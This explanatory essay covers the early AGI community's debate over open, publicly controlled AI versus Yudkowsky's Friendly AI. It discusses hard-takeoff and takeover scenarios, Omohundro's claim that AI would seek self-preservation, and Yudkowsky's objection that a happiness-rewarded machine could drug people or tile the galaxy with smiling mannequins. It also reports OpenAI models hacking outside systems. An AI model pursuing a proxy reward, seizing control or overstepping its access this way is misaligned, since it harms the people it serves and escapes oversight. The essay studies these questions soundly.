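# Early arguments in the AGI community for transparency and social control of advanced AI

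## The AGI community of the 2000s and its dispute over who should control AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. In the 2000s the phrase also became the name of a small research community, which held its first full conference in Memphis, Tennessee, in March 2008. Most of its members worked on how to build AGI, but a few people in and around the community asked who should control it. They argued that its builders should work in the open and that society should direct them through law, regulation and public opinion. The central text is Bill Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008), a five-page paper from a workshop that followed the Memphis conference. James Hughes, Jamais Cascio and Ben Goertzel made related arguments. The best-known alternative came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put the technical problem of designing a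 safe machine ahead of politics.

### What set AGI research apart

The first AI researchers wanted to build thinking machines. This proved very hard, and most of the field moved to programs for particular jobs, such as playing chess. In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Goertzel (2007) circulated a call for papers for the Memphis conference. It used the community's name for such programs, "narrow AI", and described a growing wish to return to the original aim.

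The name "AGI" came from a search for a book title. In about 2002 Goertzel, of the AI software company Novamente, was editing a collection of papers with Cassio Pennachin. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, their working title was "Real AI", which they knew would cause trouble, and the researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 article on the risks of future technology, but Goertzel learned of that only years later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for much the same thing. The editors disliked that phrase, partly because it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and partly because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

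In the book, Goertzel and Pennachin distinguished AGI work from ordinary AI research as "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". Most AI researchers of the time did not expect to build a general intelligence soon, so they had less reason than AGI researchers to ask who would control it.

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said he fully realised at a first small workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even AGI projects, which they hid for fear of their reputations. He had organised the workshop with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality. The two of them, mostly Klein, paid for it from limited personal funds so that researchers could attend free. Goertzel said a main goal of this community-building was to attract money and collaborators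 for his own projects.

### Where they argued

Much of the early argument took place by email. Yudkowsky started a mailing list named SL4, which split off from the list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former participant's memoir, the letters stood for "Shock Level 4". Yudkowsky had graded ideas about future technology by how far they lay beyond what a person already knew, and the list was named after the most shocking grade. An important topic on the list was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and persuaded the memoir's author but not everyone.

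SL4 had a moderator and a fairly narrow remit. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics. Members discussed openness there years before Hibbard's paper. Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, directed a correspondent to SL4's recent discussions of an open source "seed AI", a first program able to improve itself. There was also a separate AGI mailing list, to which Goertzel sent the conference announcement he had posted on SL4.

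The Singularity Summits brought the subject to a larger audience. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which machines more intelligent than people take over their own development, after which nobody can foresee what happens. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) founded the series in 2006. SIAI, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Tyler Emerson, one of the people who introduced the first Summit, wrote to correct Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, saying that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program had organised the meeting and that the Singularity Institute was one of several co-sponsors.

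Three days before that meeting, Hibbard (2006) complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that no speaker seemed likely to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He thought Hughes was the obvious person to do it and found it puzzling that the programme did not include him. Hughes spoke the following year, as did Cascio and Goertzel. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, written for *Reason* magazine, that about 600 people attended that second Summit, in San Francisco.

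The Memphis conference, AGI-08, was smaller and more academic. Its organisers accepted 49 of 66 submissions and counted more than 130 people at the conference and more than 60 at the workshop afterwards. They did not favour any of the rival technical approaches, and the programme included logic-based reasoning, brain modelling, robots and virtual animals. Hibbard also did technical work. In the session on learning, he presented a paper on adversarial sequence prediction, a contest in which one program tries to predict another's next move while the other tries to be unpredictable.

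The AGI-08 workshop addressed the "Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications" of AGI. Futurist conferences had already discussed these, but the organisers thought such discussions were not always based on a full knowledge of the science. They wanted one that took account of the work just presented in Memphis. Hugo de Garis gave one of the ten talks, "The Artilect War", about a future conflict over whether to build godlike machines. Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed stages of ethical development for AGI systems. Steve Omohundro spoke on "The Basic AI Drives"; he had told the 2007 Summit, as Bailey reported, that self-improving machines would seek efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity. Another talk dealt with consciousness, and another with designing possible futures. Hibbard's contribution concerned law, public opinion and the conduct of the people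 who would build the machines.

### The people and their quarrel

Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote software for turning scientific data into pictures. By his account, his 1989 program Vis5D was the first open source system for three-dimensional visualization. He had been writing about intelligent machines for seven years when he spoke in Memphis. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his running list of his writings, dates the first publication to February 2001. It also lists critiques of the Singularity Institute's plans in 2003 and 2005, and a call in 2005 for humanity to exercise "collective, democratic control" over the technology of mind. By then he had worked out proposals for regulating the goals built into intelligent machines.

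Bailey reported that at the 2007 Summit, Hughes, executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), suggested treating dangerous AI somewhat like nuclear weapons, so that perhaps only governments could own it. Cascio, whom Elon University introduced as the founder of Open the Future, wrote about emerging technologies and cultural change. The title of IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007) summarizes his message at the same Summit.

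Yudkowsky's programme was Friendly AI, his term for advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. Luke Muehlhauser, who headed the institute in 2013, publicly described the research problem as making sure that the first self-improving machines are friendly to humans and stay that way. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that this formulation had "an awful lot of assumptions" in it. One of them is that the first such machines matter far more than later ones, which is natural to assume if one expects a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to far greater intelligence that happens too fast for society to respond.

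The reasoning behind a hard takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, and if that technology increases intelligence, the improved intelligence can do the next round of improvement better than the last, and so on. At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky gave the example, reported by Bailey, of a mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain and so would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. No legislature works that fast, so if AI develops this way, the only safeguards that count are the ones the builders put in beforehand. If progress is slow enough for voters to notice it and governments to act, political action can make a real difference. Hibbard expected slow progress, with years or even decades between human-level AI and the explosive increase in intelligence.

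The disagreement was therefore partly about forecasting, but Hibbard also saw a difference of attitude. He described Yudkowsky as openly contemptuous of regulation, and wrote that "it appears" the Singularity Institute meant to build a friendly AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react. This is an opponent's description. Hibbard reported that another speaker at the 2006 Summit, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, wanted to prohibit the new technologies, which Hibbard thought both shameful and politically impossible. Kurzweil favoured regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but doubted that any purely technical strategy could restrain AI, because a greater intelligence would get around the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard replied that machines should be designed not to want to harm people, and he thought the Singularity Institute agreed with him on this,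 except on details.

The camps also overlapped. Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research in early 2007, and under him it sponsored OpenCog, an open source AGI project. Hibbard took this as a sign that the institute might be softening its position.

### Openness, understanding and control

Open source software has source code, the text that programmers write, that anyone may read, use and change. Hibbard calls for AI of this kind in the title of his paper. In the paper, he also calls for transparency and for changes in law and public opinion. These are three separate goals, and achieving one does not necessarily achieve the others.

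Transparency of development means that the public knows how an AI system is designed to work, who controls it and what they use it for. Transparency of a system is the degree to which people can inspect it and understand why it behaves as it does. Social control means that society directs AI through law, regulation and public opinion, rather than leaving this to its builders alone.

Suppose a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan, and publishes the program's code, the records it learned from, its purpose and the names of the managers in charge. The program is a neural network with a billion parameters, and no law covers it. Its development is fully transparent, but the bank's own engineers cannot explain why it refused Mrs Jones a loan, and she can do nothing about it.

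The program could instead be a single page of rules that any clerk could follow from application to decision, with the bank keeping the page in a safe. The system itself would then be transparent, but the public would know nothing about it and have no say in it.

Society can also have control without either sort of transparency. Suppose a bank's lending program is both secret and baffling, but the legislature has limited how lenders may treat applicants. Inspectors send in invented applications, compare the answers, and can order the bank to switch the program off.

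Each may help the others in practice, but anyone who claims this needs to argue for it. Hibbard defines transparency as people who make decisions on behalf of others letting those others know their decisions and circumstances, which is transparency of development. He also claims that many readers of an open design will find its errors, but this requires some transparency of the system too, since readers cannot check what they cannot follow. The difference between the two kinds of transparency was easier to overlook in 2008, when many AGI designs consisted largely of handwritten rules and procedures, than it is with a trained neural network. In the paper's abstract, he describes open source design as an aid to legal and economic change that has to happen anyway, and he did not suppose that publishing the code would put the public in charge.

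### The position in outline

By 2008, Hibbard was arguing that in the twenty-first century people would build machines significantly more intelligent than humans. These machines would do every job more efficiently than people can, which under existing law would make their owners very rich and leave most others with no way to earn a living. They might also let a small group rule everyone else. Hibbard therefore argued that society should change its laws, including those on how AI may be designed, and that a broad public movement should press for AI that benefits everybody. He also thought that builders should publish their designs, because openness would make these goals easier and safer to achieve. Hughes, Cascio and Goertzel each shared parts of this view, but not necessarily all of it.

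It rests on several arguments, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

1. The public should control what AI is built to want, because the consequences fall on everyone and the owners' interests are not the same as everyone's.
2. The people who design and pay for AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not, and the temptation to serve themselves will be intense. Transparency is the usual remedy for that kind of corruption.
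3. If nobody can guarantee that a design will stay friendly, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for its flaws. If somebody does produce a proof, open publication is still the best way to find the mistakes in it.
4. Open development encourages cooperation in politics, since it shows the public that they and the experts they trust have a part in the decisions.
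5. Open designs will also reach malicious and incompetent people, but competent people with good intentions can stay ahead of them, provided that progress is gradual enough for democratic governments to respond.
6. Secrecy may have worked for nuclear and biological weapons, but AI is a poor match for them: an elite that used such weapons would damage its own economy and legitimacy, whereas one that used AI selfishly would gain power.

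## The case for public control of what AI is built to want

Hibbard treated open publication as an aid to public control of AI, so the case for control has to come first. He made it most fully in two papers. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, called for a "broad public movement" to regulate the design of such machines. Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, explained which assumptions of present society the new technology would overturn. Together they give an argument with five steps:

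1. People live together under laws, morals and conventions which assume that everyone has roughly the same intelligence, the same basic motives and a limited lifespan.
2. During the twenty-first century, technology will make all three assumptions false.
3. The most intelligent minds will then hold most of the power, and will use it for whatever they happen to want.
4. Nobody can redesign human nature, but builders can choose the motives of a machine.
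5. Companies and governments will choose motives that serve themselves unless an informed public, acting through democratic government, makes them do otherwise.

### Why equality would end

Hibbard took the idea of a social contract from Thomas Hobbes, whose 1651 version gave rulers and subjects different rights. Modern societies give everyone the same rights, apart from the powers that go with an office, and Hibbard saw this as part of a long, uneven trend towards equality. Most countries have ended slavery, and many have replaced monarchs with elected leaders and provide schooling for all. He attributed the trend to the human instinct for fairness and to people's roughly equal intelligence.

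People are roughly equal in intelligence compared with what machines might attain. Hibbard argued that this holds even for Garry Kasparov, because computers had already matched the chess skill that sets him apart, while the skills he shares with everyone, such as language and movement, were still far beyond them. Computers have since matched people at language too.

Many laws rely on the three assumptions. A competitive economy offers equal opportunity only if the competitors are roughly matched. Tax codes depend on people wanting much the same things. Pensions that last until death and inheritance taxes that break up family fortunes depend on people dying.

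In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, a talk for the 2011 AGI conference, Hibbard used the number of people a mind can know well, about 200 for a human, as a rough measure of its power. Google's servers already held the search histories of hundreds of millions of users, and he expected these to grow into detailed models of the users' minds once the servers could hold a conversation. A mind that knew billions of people could predict and influence politics and markets person by person. Two such minds could discuss public affairs in terms no ordinary person could follow, and if they had ordinary human motives, they would exclude everyone else from the decision, as adults exclude children. Some people already had nearly a million times the average wealth, and if they could buy intelligence in proportion and live indefinitely, they would end up owning the world. Hibbard described this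 as a feedback loop in which wealth buys intelligence and intelligence brings more wealth.

Hibbard's account of history is weaker than his forecast. Slavery and monarchy lasted for thousands of years among people who were as equal in intelligence as people are now, so rough equality cannot have produced the trend by itself. But Hibbard needed only the more modest claim that a huge inequality would reverse the trend, and he had better evidence for that. The law already gives children and animals a different status from adults, and in the first half of the twentieth century the United States and other countries forcibly sterilised people they judged mentally deficient.

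Hibbard worried about the motives of organisations as much as those of individuals. Human beings mix self-interest with compassion, but a company could build a mind that values only profit, and a government could build one that values only power. He compared the owners of such a mind to shareholders in mining companies whose operations poison people in distant places. The shareholders would be horrified if they saw the poisoning, but it happens out of their sight.

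### What the machines should value

Hibbard used a machine's "values" in a fairly technical sense, drawn from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out behaviour and learns to repeat whatever brings it more of a numerical reward. Hibbard believed that brains also work this way. In this theory, a mind has a set of rewards, a method of learning behaviour that increases them, and a model of the world that helps it work out which action led to which reward. It also has a discount rate, which sets how much a future reward counts relative to a present one. Nobody knew how to build a learning method or a world model good enough for general intelligence, but people could already discuss which rewards and discount rate they wanted, and Hibbard thought the law should regulate those choices.

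In the 2008 paper he proposed that any mind allowed to become far more intelligent than people naturally are should, in return, have to care about everyone else's long-term satisfaction with their lives. This condition would apply to people who enlarged their own brains as well as to machines. He chose expressed happiness over any formula for well-being because it leaves each person free to judge their own life. He also wanted a discount rate that strongly favoured the long term, so that machines would not pander to immediate pleasure.

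Further provisions dealt with ways this could go wrong. A machine might take resources from people to improve its predictions, so it should add computing power only when it expects a net gain in happiness. It might kill incurably miserable people, so it should count the dead as maximally unhappy. A majority might be happiest oppressing a minority, so the 2005 paper follows the philosopher John Rawls and has the machine do most for the least happy.

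Counting the dead as maximally unhappy fits poorly with serving the least happy first, because the machine would have to devote most of its effort to people it cannot help. Hibbard noticed that incurably unhappy people could cause the same problem, but wrote only that it should be avoided. In 2008 he proposed weighting unhappiness more than happiness, which would at least let the machine help the living. But each death would still count as a permanent loss, so the machine might prefer that no more mortals be born.

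Hibbard did not consider his own views on such details final. He thought disputes about wealth and euthanasia showed that politics would have to settle what machines value. But he also argued for valuing everyone's happiness, and public control does not guarantee that. A public that controlled the motives of AI might choose universal happiness, or it might choose only the happiness of its own nation or religion.

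### A movement, and a wider programme

Hibbard trusted democracies to do reasonably well on issues that voters care about, but thought lobbyists usually decide the rest. He therefore saw a need for a movement like those for the environment, consumer safety and the control of weapons. It would have to take a position between the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called in 2000 for society to give up the most dangerous technologies, and the libertarians among the transhumanists, people who want to use technology to improve on human nature. Hibbard argued against Joy that the benefits were too attractive to refuse and that outlaw projects would become easier to hide. He answered the libertarians by pointing out that nobody claims a right to experiment with nuclear weapons. He wanted public research money to help lawful projects outcompete unlawful ones, and treaties to extend the rules abroad.

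Hibbard chose Social Security, the US pension system, as the first campaign issue. Its trustees plan 75 years ahead and expected productivity growth to slow, which had led to proposals for a higher retirement age. If machines were going to take every job within that period, the sensible policy was to lower the retirement age gradually to birth, as the roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested. Hibbard noted that nobody in the pensions debate had brought this up, perhaps for fear of ridicule.

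James Hughes was Hibbard's closest ally on regulation. Replying to him on the mailing lists in May 2006, Hughes agreed that the subject had received too little attention, and recommended moderate rules partly to head off demands for a complete ban. At the Singularity Summit the next year, in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) offered a programme that relied much less on designing motives. He believed that motives can drift. People learn to override their moral intuitions, and he expected machines to be able to edit theirs.

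So Hughes wanted defences outside the machine. Governments and security firms already cooperated against computer viruses, and he proposed that they also develop detectors and countermeasures for self-willed machine intelligence, whether it evolved on the internet or someone released it by accident or malice. Such an intelligence could do harm without being clever, as cockroaches and rats do. He cited that week's news that the Storm Worm, a program that had taken over as many as two million computers, was attacking the machines of researchers who tried to examine it. He acknowledged that the police might need powerful AI to catch powerful AI, and he doubted they could control it any better than a soldier can control an elephant on a battlefield.

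For AI that people build on purpose, he suggested licences. The operator of a system as dangerous as a car would have to show that he is fit to handle it, as a driver does. For systems more dangerous than that, he suggested government ownership and possibly a ban. To deal with unemployment, he proposed a general social wage, an income for everyone out of what robots produce, so that the gains would not go only to the owners of capital and the few people still in work.

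This programme shows that one can accept Hibbard's diagnosis without his remedy. A social wage would feed the unemployed whatever the machines valued, and a licence limits what a system's owner may do with it. Hughes also had a moral doubt about fixing machines' motives by law. Making a sentient machine put human interests before its own looked to him like thought control, and he compared it with forcing racists to undergo re-education. He thought that machines able to understand and obey the obligations of a democracy should have the right to own property and vote. Hibbard expected machines designed to serve people to find all the fulfilment they needed in doing so, which addresses the worry about their happiness but not about their freedom.

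### The quarrel with the Singularity Institute

Neither man's proposals appealed to Yudkowsky, who gave his reasons in a long argument on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists in May 2003. Hibbard (2003) began the argument with *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. The institute's main document on Friendly AI predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make AI safe. Hibbard thought that individual researchers might have the crucial ideas and mean well, but that the ideas would soon reach the owners of five-billion-dollar computers, who would decide what the machines valued.

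Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that the danger was people destroying the world by accident. He argued that someone who tried to build a profit-maximising AI would cause a disaster instead, because he would not understand enough to make it do what he meant. Anyone who did understand enough could give the AI values representative of all humanity, and Yudkowsky found it "hard to believe" that such a person would use it for something "small and mean", so he saw nothing to fight over. He also thought government rules would not help, because he himself could not write rules that would keep a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them.

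He listed and rejected six assumptions behind Hibbard's politics, including that AI would improve gradually and at about the same rate for everyone, that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe, and that society and the builders would have a conflict of interest worth voting on. He added that he might regard control of AI systems as ordinary politics if they could not rapidly improve themselves.

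The weakest part of Yudkowsky's argument is his confidence in the motives of skilled builders. He offered no evidence for it beyond his own disbelief, and many brilliant people have worked for small and mean purposes. His doubt about inspectors is much better founded. Hibbard replied that governments already inspect the designs of nuclear power stations, but they can do so because engineers know what makes a reactor safe. In 2003 nobody had comparable knowledge of AI motives, so an inspector would have had nothing to check a design against. Hibbard's point about conflicts of interest was stronger, because an AI that maximised profits might enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory might kill a lot of people.

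Ben Goertzel thought that most of the disagreement stemmed from different expectations about whether the takeoff would be hard or gradual. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find reassuring. Hibbard conceded that regulation would be useless in a hard takeoff, but he did not want rules straight away because he expected slow progress. He wrote that regulation would do more harm than good while researchers had nothing close to real intelligence.

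When the time came, designers would have to satisfy regulators that their systems were safe, so officials would not have to work it out alone. Outlaw projects would be at a disadvantage because they would have to hide their computers and staff. He admitted that regulation might fail, but put the probability of unsafe AI without it close to 1. He did not show how he calculated that figure, which depends on his view that wealthy institutions would compromise safety even for mildly selfish reasons.

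### One enforceable rule

Yudkowsky then asked for "one specific regulation", precise enough for a government to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely if the government tried. He wrote that nobody who favoured regulating AI had yet been able to meet this challenge. Hibbard answered on 29 May, after admitting that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement.

Hibbard's rule covered any artefact that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine must have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to measure happiness from facial expressions, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10<sup>15</sup>, and would have allowed exemptions for large but harmless learning programs.

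Hibbard described two ways to enforce public control. Under the strict one, only a government project could build such machines, on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project might include several competing designs, and the National Academies would oversee their review. The milder version also allowed licensed private projects, as long as government inspectors sat in the design teams. To help catch illegal projects, the few companies that make chips could design powerful ones to stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate. The police could also recruit informers, since ambitious projects involve many people and people fall out. An international body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would coordinate inspection between countries. Hibbard also listed events that could wreck the plan, including human-level AI that ran on a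 tiny fraction of the expected computing power, and Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles.

This is a specific regulation, which Yudkowsky had claimed never to have heard. Much of it looks enforceable too, because big computers and chip factories are hard to hide. The numbers became outdated. Hibbard thought chips with 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second would be plenty for home use, but graphics cards for computer games passed that in 2008, and a single data-centre chip of the 2020s can do about 10<sup>15</sup>. However, he had called N a guess, and a regulator could have raised it.

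The wording has worse problems. If developers train a neural network and then freeze it before release, its responses no longer change in the way the definition describes, so the most capable product of the learning process could fall outside the rule. The rule also requires human happiness to be a machine's *only* initial value. Read literally, this bans the design in Hibbard's own 2005 paper, which also needs a reward for accurate prediction to learn how the world works. Lawyers and engineers could repair both faults, and Hibbard expected a real regulation to be much longer than his.

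They could not so easily fix the choice of value. Yudkowsky had asked for a rule that would make a good outcome more likely, and Hibbard's rule does so only if a machine that values expressions of happiness is safe. If such a machine is dangerous, the law would require every project that obeys it to build one. Hibbard met the demand for detail and partly met the demand for enforceability, but he had not shown that his rule would do any good.

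### Smiles and mannequins

Yudkowsky attacked this point on the same day. He argued that a machine that wanted to see happy faces, voices and gestures could drug everybody, or replace humanity with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" displaying the signs of happiness. The design would appear to work while the machine was too weak to do either, so nobody would discover the fault in time. He added that democracy "does not confer infallibility", and that Hibbard had just shown how its errors could be fatal.

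Hibbard thought the objection confused an intelligent mind with a simple reflex. A baby loves its mother because of warmth, milk and smiles, but as it learns about the world, it connects these rewards to a rich understanding of who she is. Hibbard loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, and it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. An intelligent machine, he thought, would likewise learn that human happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends. He also argued that Yudkowsky's objection would work against any value that refers to something observable, and that the Singularity Institute avoided it only by leaving its own key words undefined, which gave ill-intentioned builders a loophole. On democracy, he said people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute.

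In the 2005 paper he put the reply more briefly. The objection assumes that humans can recognise people and their happiness better than a super-intelligent machine can, "which is absurd". The argument resumed the following year, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used Hibbard's proposal as an example of how to go wrong, with the galaxy covered in molecular pictures of smiley faces. Beside it he set a story about a US Army neural network. Researchers trained it to spot tanks in photographs, and it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days. (Yudkowsky noted that the story may be apocryphal.)

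In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using the kind of network the army had used, and that machines able to surpass human intelligence would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a person. In a newer version of his proposal, the machine would keep relearning what counts as a human being and as happiness, and would judge its success by whether the people it currently recognised as human agreed.

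Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied that greater intelligence would not help, because the machine would not use it to work out what the programmers had meant. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote. Training rewards whatever the learned test accepts, and the programmers can correct the test only on cases that come up. A young machine cannot fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, so the programmers never teach it that such faces do not count. By the time it can, the frowns of a few programmers no longer matter. He saw no relevant difference in the newer version.

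Yudkowsky was right on the narrow question. He argued that a machine whose reward responds to both people and dolls has no reason to care about the difference, even if it knows the difference. Hibbard kept showing that a super-intelligent machine would know, which Yudkowsky had not denied. Hibbard never replaced his wife with a tape recording, because he wanted her and not just the sound. He needed to explain how a machine would also come to want the right thing. Continual relearning does not obviously help, because a machine that counted mannequins as people could then count their agreement as confirmation.

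Yet Hibbard's counter-charge was also strong. Yudkowsky had admitted in 2003 that his own theory of Friendly AI was incomplete and that he lacked a full specification. If neither man could say what values to give the machine, it was too early to fix those values in law or to plan to build it. The objection does not apply to the other half of Hibbard's proposal, because licences, inspections and limits on large computers do not depend on his theory of happiness. A government could use them to stop a project as well as to approve one.

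### Local and majoritarian strategies

Hibbard asked what Yudkowsky would rely on if not government. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that a small nonprofit such as SIAI could build AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense, and argued that the government would take over the project if it did. In 1977 George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and the authorities had threatened him with prison if he continued or publicised the work. Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked how the institute would enforce its design except through government, and he raised the question again in *Open Source AI*.

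The closest thing to an answer is in the finished chapter, where Yudkowsky (2008) sorted ways of reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place to complete a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the world's governments, to act together. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses. Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies hopeless. He thought majoritarian ones were possible, but that they take decades and most movements fail. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

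Which kind of approach can work depends on facts about AI that voting cannot change. A political approach might work if the first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and if a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority. Yudkowsky, who had challenged Hibbard five years earlier to name one useful regulation, allowed that legislation might be enough in that case. It could require researchers to report publicly how they meant to make their systems friendly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage.

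But he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not, and that after such a jump almost everything would depend on the first mind to make it. Someone would therefore have to build a Friendly AI at the first attempt, before anyone else built an AI carelessly. He also thought it was safer to plan for fast progress. A plan suited to slow progress would fail catastrophically if progress were fast, but technical work done for the fast case would still be useful if progress were slow, and the researchers could then switch to persuading the majority.

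The work would still be useful, but switching to political action would not be easy, because by Yudkowsky's own account a political movement takes decades and whole careers to build. People who start one only after learning that progress is slow have lost some of the time they needed, which is why Hibbard wanted to begin early. Yudkowsky still preferred local action after the chapter. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and described his organisation's mission as "just go do it".

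### Bans, and the rules that came

Goertzel distrusted government controls for different reasons. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that a ban on AGI would fail both before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that AGI was close. Before that moment, governments would be unlikely to ban what they considered science fiction, and after it, each would have a motive to get AGI before its rivals did.

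The main AI laws in force in 2025 and 2026 fit that forecast. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and California's law on the largest developers, which is mostly about disclosure, took effect in January 2026. Neither law bans building AGI. This is consistent with Hibbard's position, since he also thought a ban impossible and asked for regulation instead. The European law has a threshold somewhat like his N. Developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train must assess and reduce serious risks. Unlike N, this threshold is based on the total number of operations used in training rather than the speed of the machine.

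Neither law does what Hibbard most wanted, which was to prescribe what a model should value. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closer by requiring that generated content uphold "core socialist values". But they apply to a system's output and not to its motives, and Hibbard was willing to trust the state to prescribe values only if it answered to voters in free elections, which China's government does not.

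## Transparency as a check on those who build AI

Voters cannot direct the builders of AI if they know nothing about what the builders are doing. The first argument of *Open Source AI* addresses this ignorance. It starts from the relation between an agent, who decides on behalf of others, and the principals, whose interests may differ from the agent's own. Lawmakers are agents of the public, and the leaders of a large corporation are agents of its owners. From there Hibbard argues in seven steps:

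1. In a specialised society, experts act as agents in many important decisions, and any agent may serve himself at his principals' expense. Hibbard calls this corruption.
2. Transparency is an essential tool for preventing corruption.
3. Super-human AI will take extreme expertise and large resources, and powerful people in government and business control those resources.
4. AI will affect humanity more profoundly than any earlier technology, so its designers and the managers of its resources represent everybody's interests.
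5. Law and public opinion do not treat these people as agents, so they may feel no duty to anyone, and the stakes will tempt even those who do.
6. Law and public opinion should therefore recognise them as humanity's agents.
7. Preventing corruption will then require transparency, "which includes an open source design for AI".

Step 4 conflates affecting everyone with representing everyone. A factory that pollutes a river affects everyone downstream who drinks the water. The law may make the factory's owners pay for the damage, but nobody thinks the owners represent those people. An agent usually acts on somebody's authority, and nobody has authorised anyone to build super-human AI on humanity's behalf.

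Hibbard could answer that the relation does not exist yet, which is why step 6 calls for a law to create it. The law already does something similar for orphans. A guardian owes loyalty to a child who did not choose him and may not understand his decisions. Guardianship fits AI builders better than Hibbard's own examples, in which somebody elects the agent. But a guardian usually has one child or a few, while humanity has conflicting interests. A builder who answered to all of humanity could defend almost any decision as good for some of his principals. The law would have to define what builders owe to people who want different things, which the paper does not do.

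Step 5 contradicts Yudkowsky, who in 2003 had doubted that anyone able to control such a machine would use it selfishly. Neither man had evidence about AI builders in particular, because they had almost nothing to misuse yet. There is more evidence now. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This does not prove that the executives were serving themselves, since people also dismiss warnings they think are mistaken. But outsiders learned of the warnings only from a newspaper and could not easily judge the executives' motives.

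### From transparency to open source

Step 7 is the most doubtful step in the argument. Hibbard defined transparency in terms of an agent's decisions and circumstances, and source code is neither. Minutes, contracts and emails would show who owns shares in the company, which warnings the managers received and what they mean to do with the AI system, but the system's code would not. Code does not even show much about a modern system itself, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training. A company could therefore publish all its code and still keep its principals from learning what they most need to know.

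Publication is only one way to check on an agent. In the large corporation, Hibbard's own example, the usual remedy is an audit. Shareholders have no right to read every invoice, but they receive accounts in a standard form, and an outside accountant who has examined the company's records tells them whether the accounts are fair. Restaurant inspectors can enter a kitchen and close it, while the recipes stay secret. Governments have begun to inspect AI too. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported that the company would allow these reviews under a voluntary executive order.

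The 2008 paper does not discuss these alternatives. Hibbard took up one of them in *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), where he objected to auditors who keep the details secret from the public. He thought the stakes were too high to trust any small group, and pointed to regulatory capture, the tendency of regulators to end up serving the industry they oversee. This is a good objection, because auditors can also have interests that conflict with the public's. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001, was also earning consulting fees from it. But the objection only supports publishing what auditors find, and does not show that the public needs the source code.

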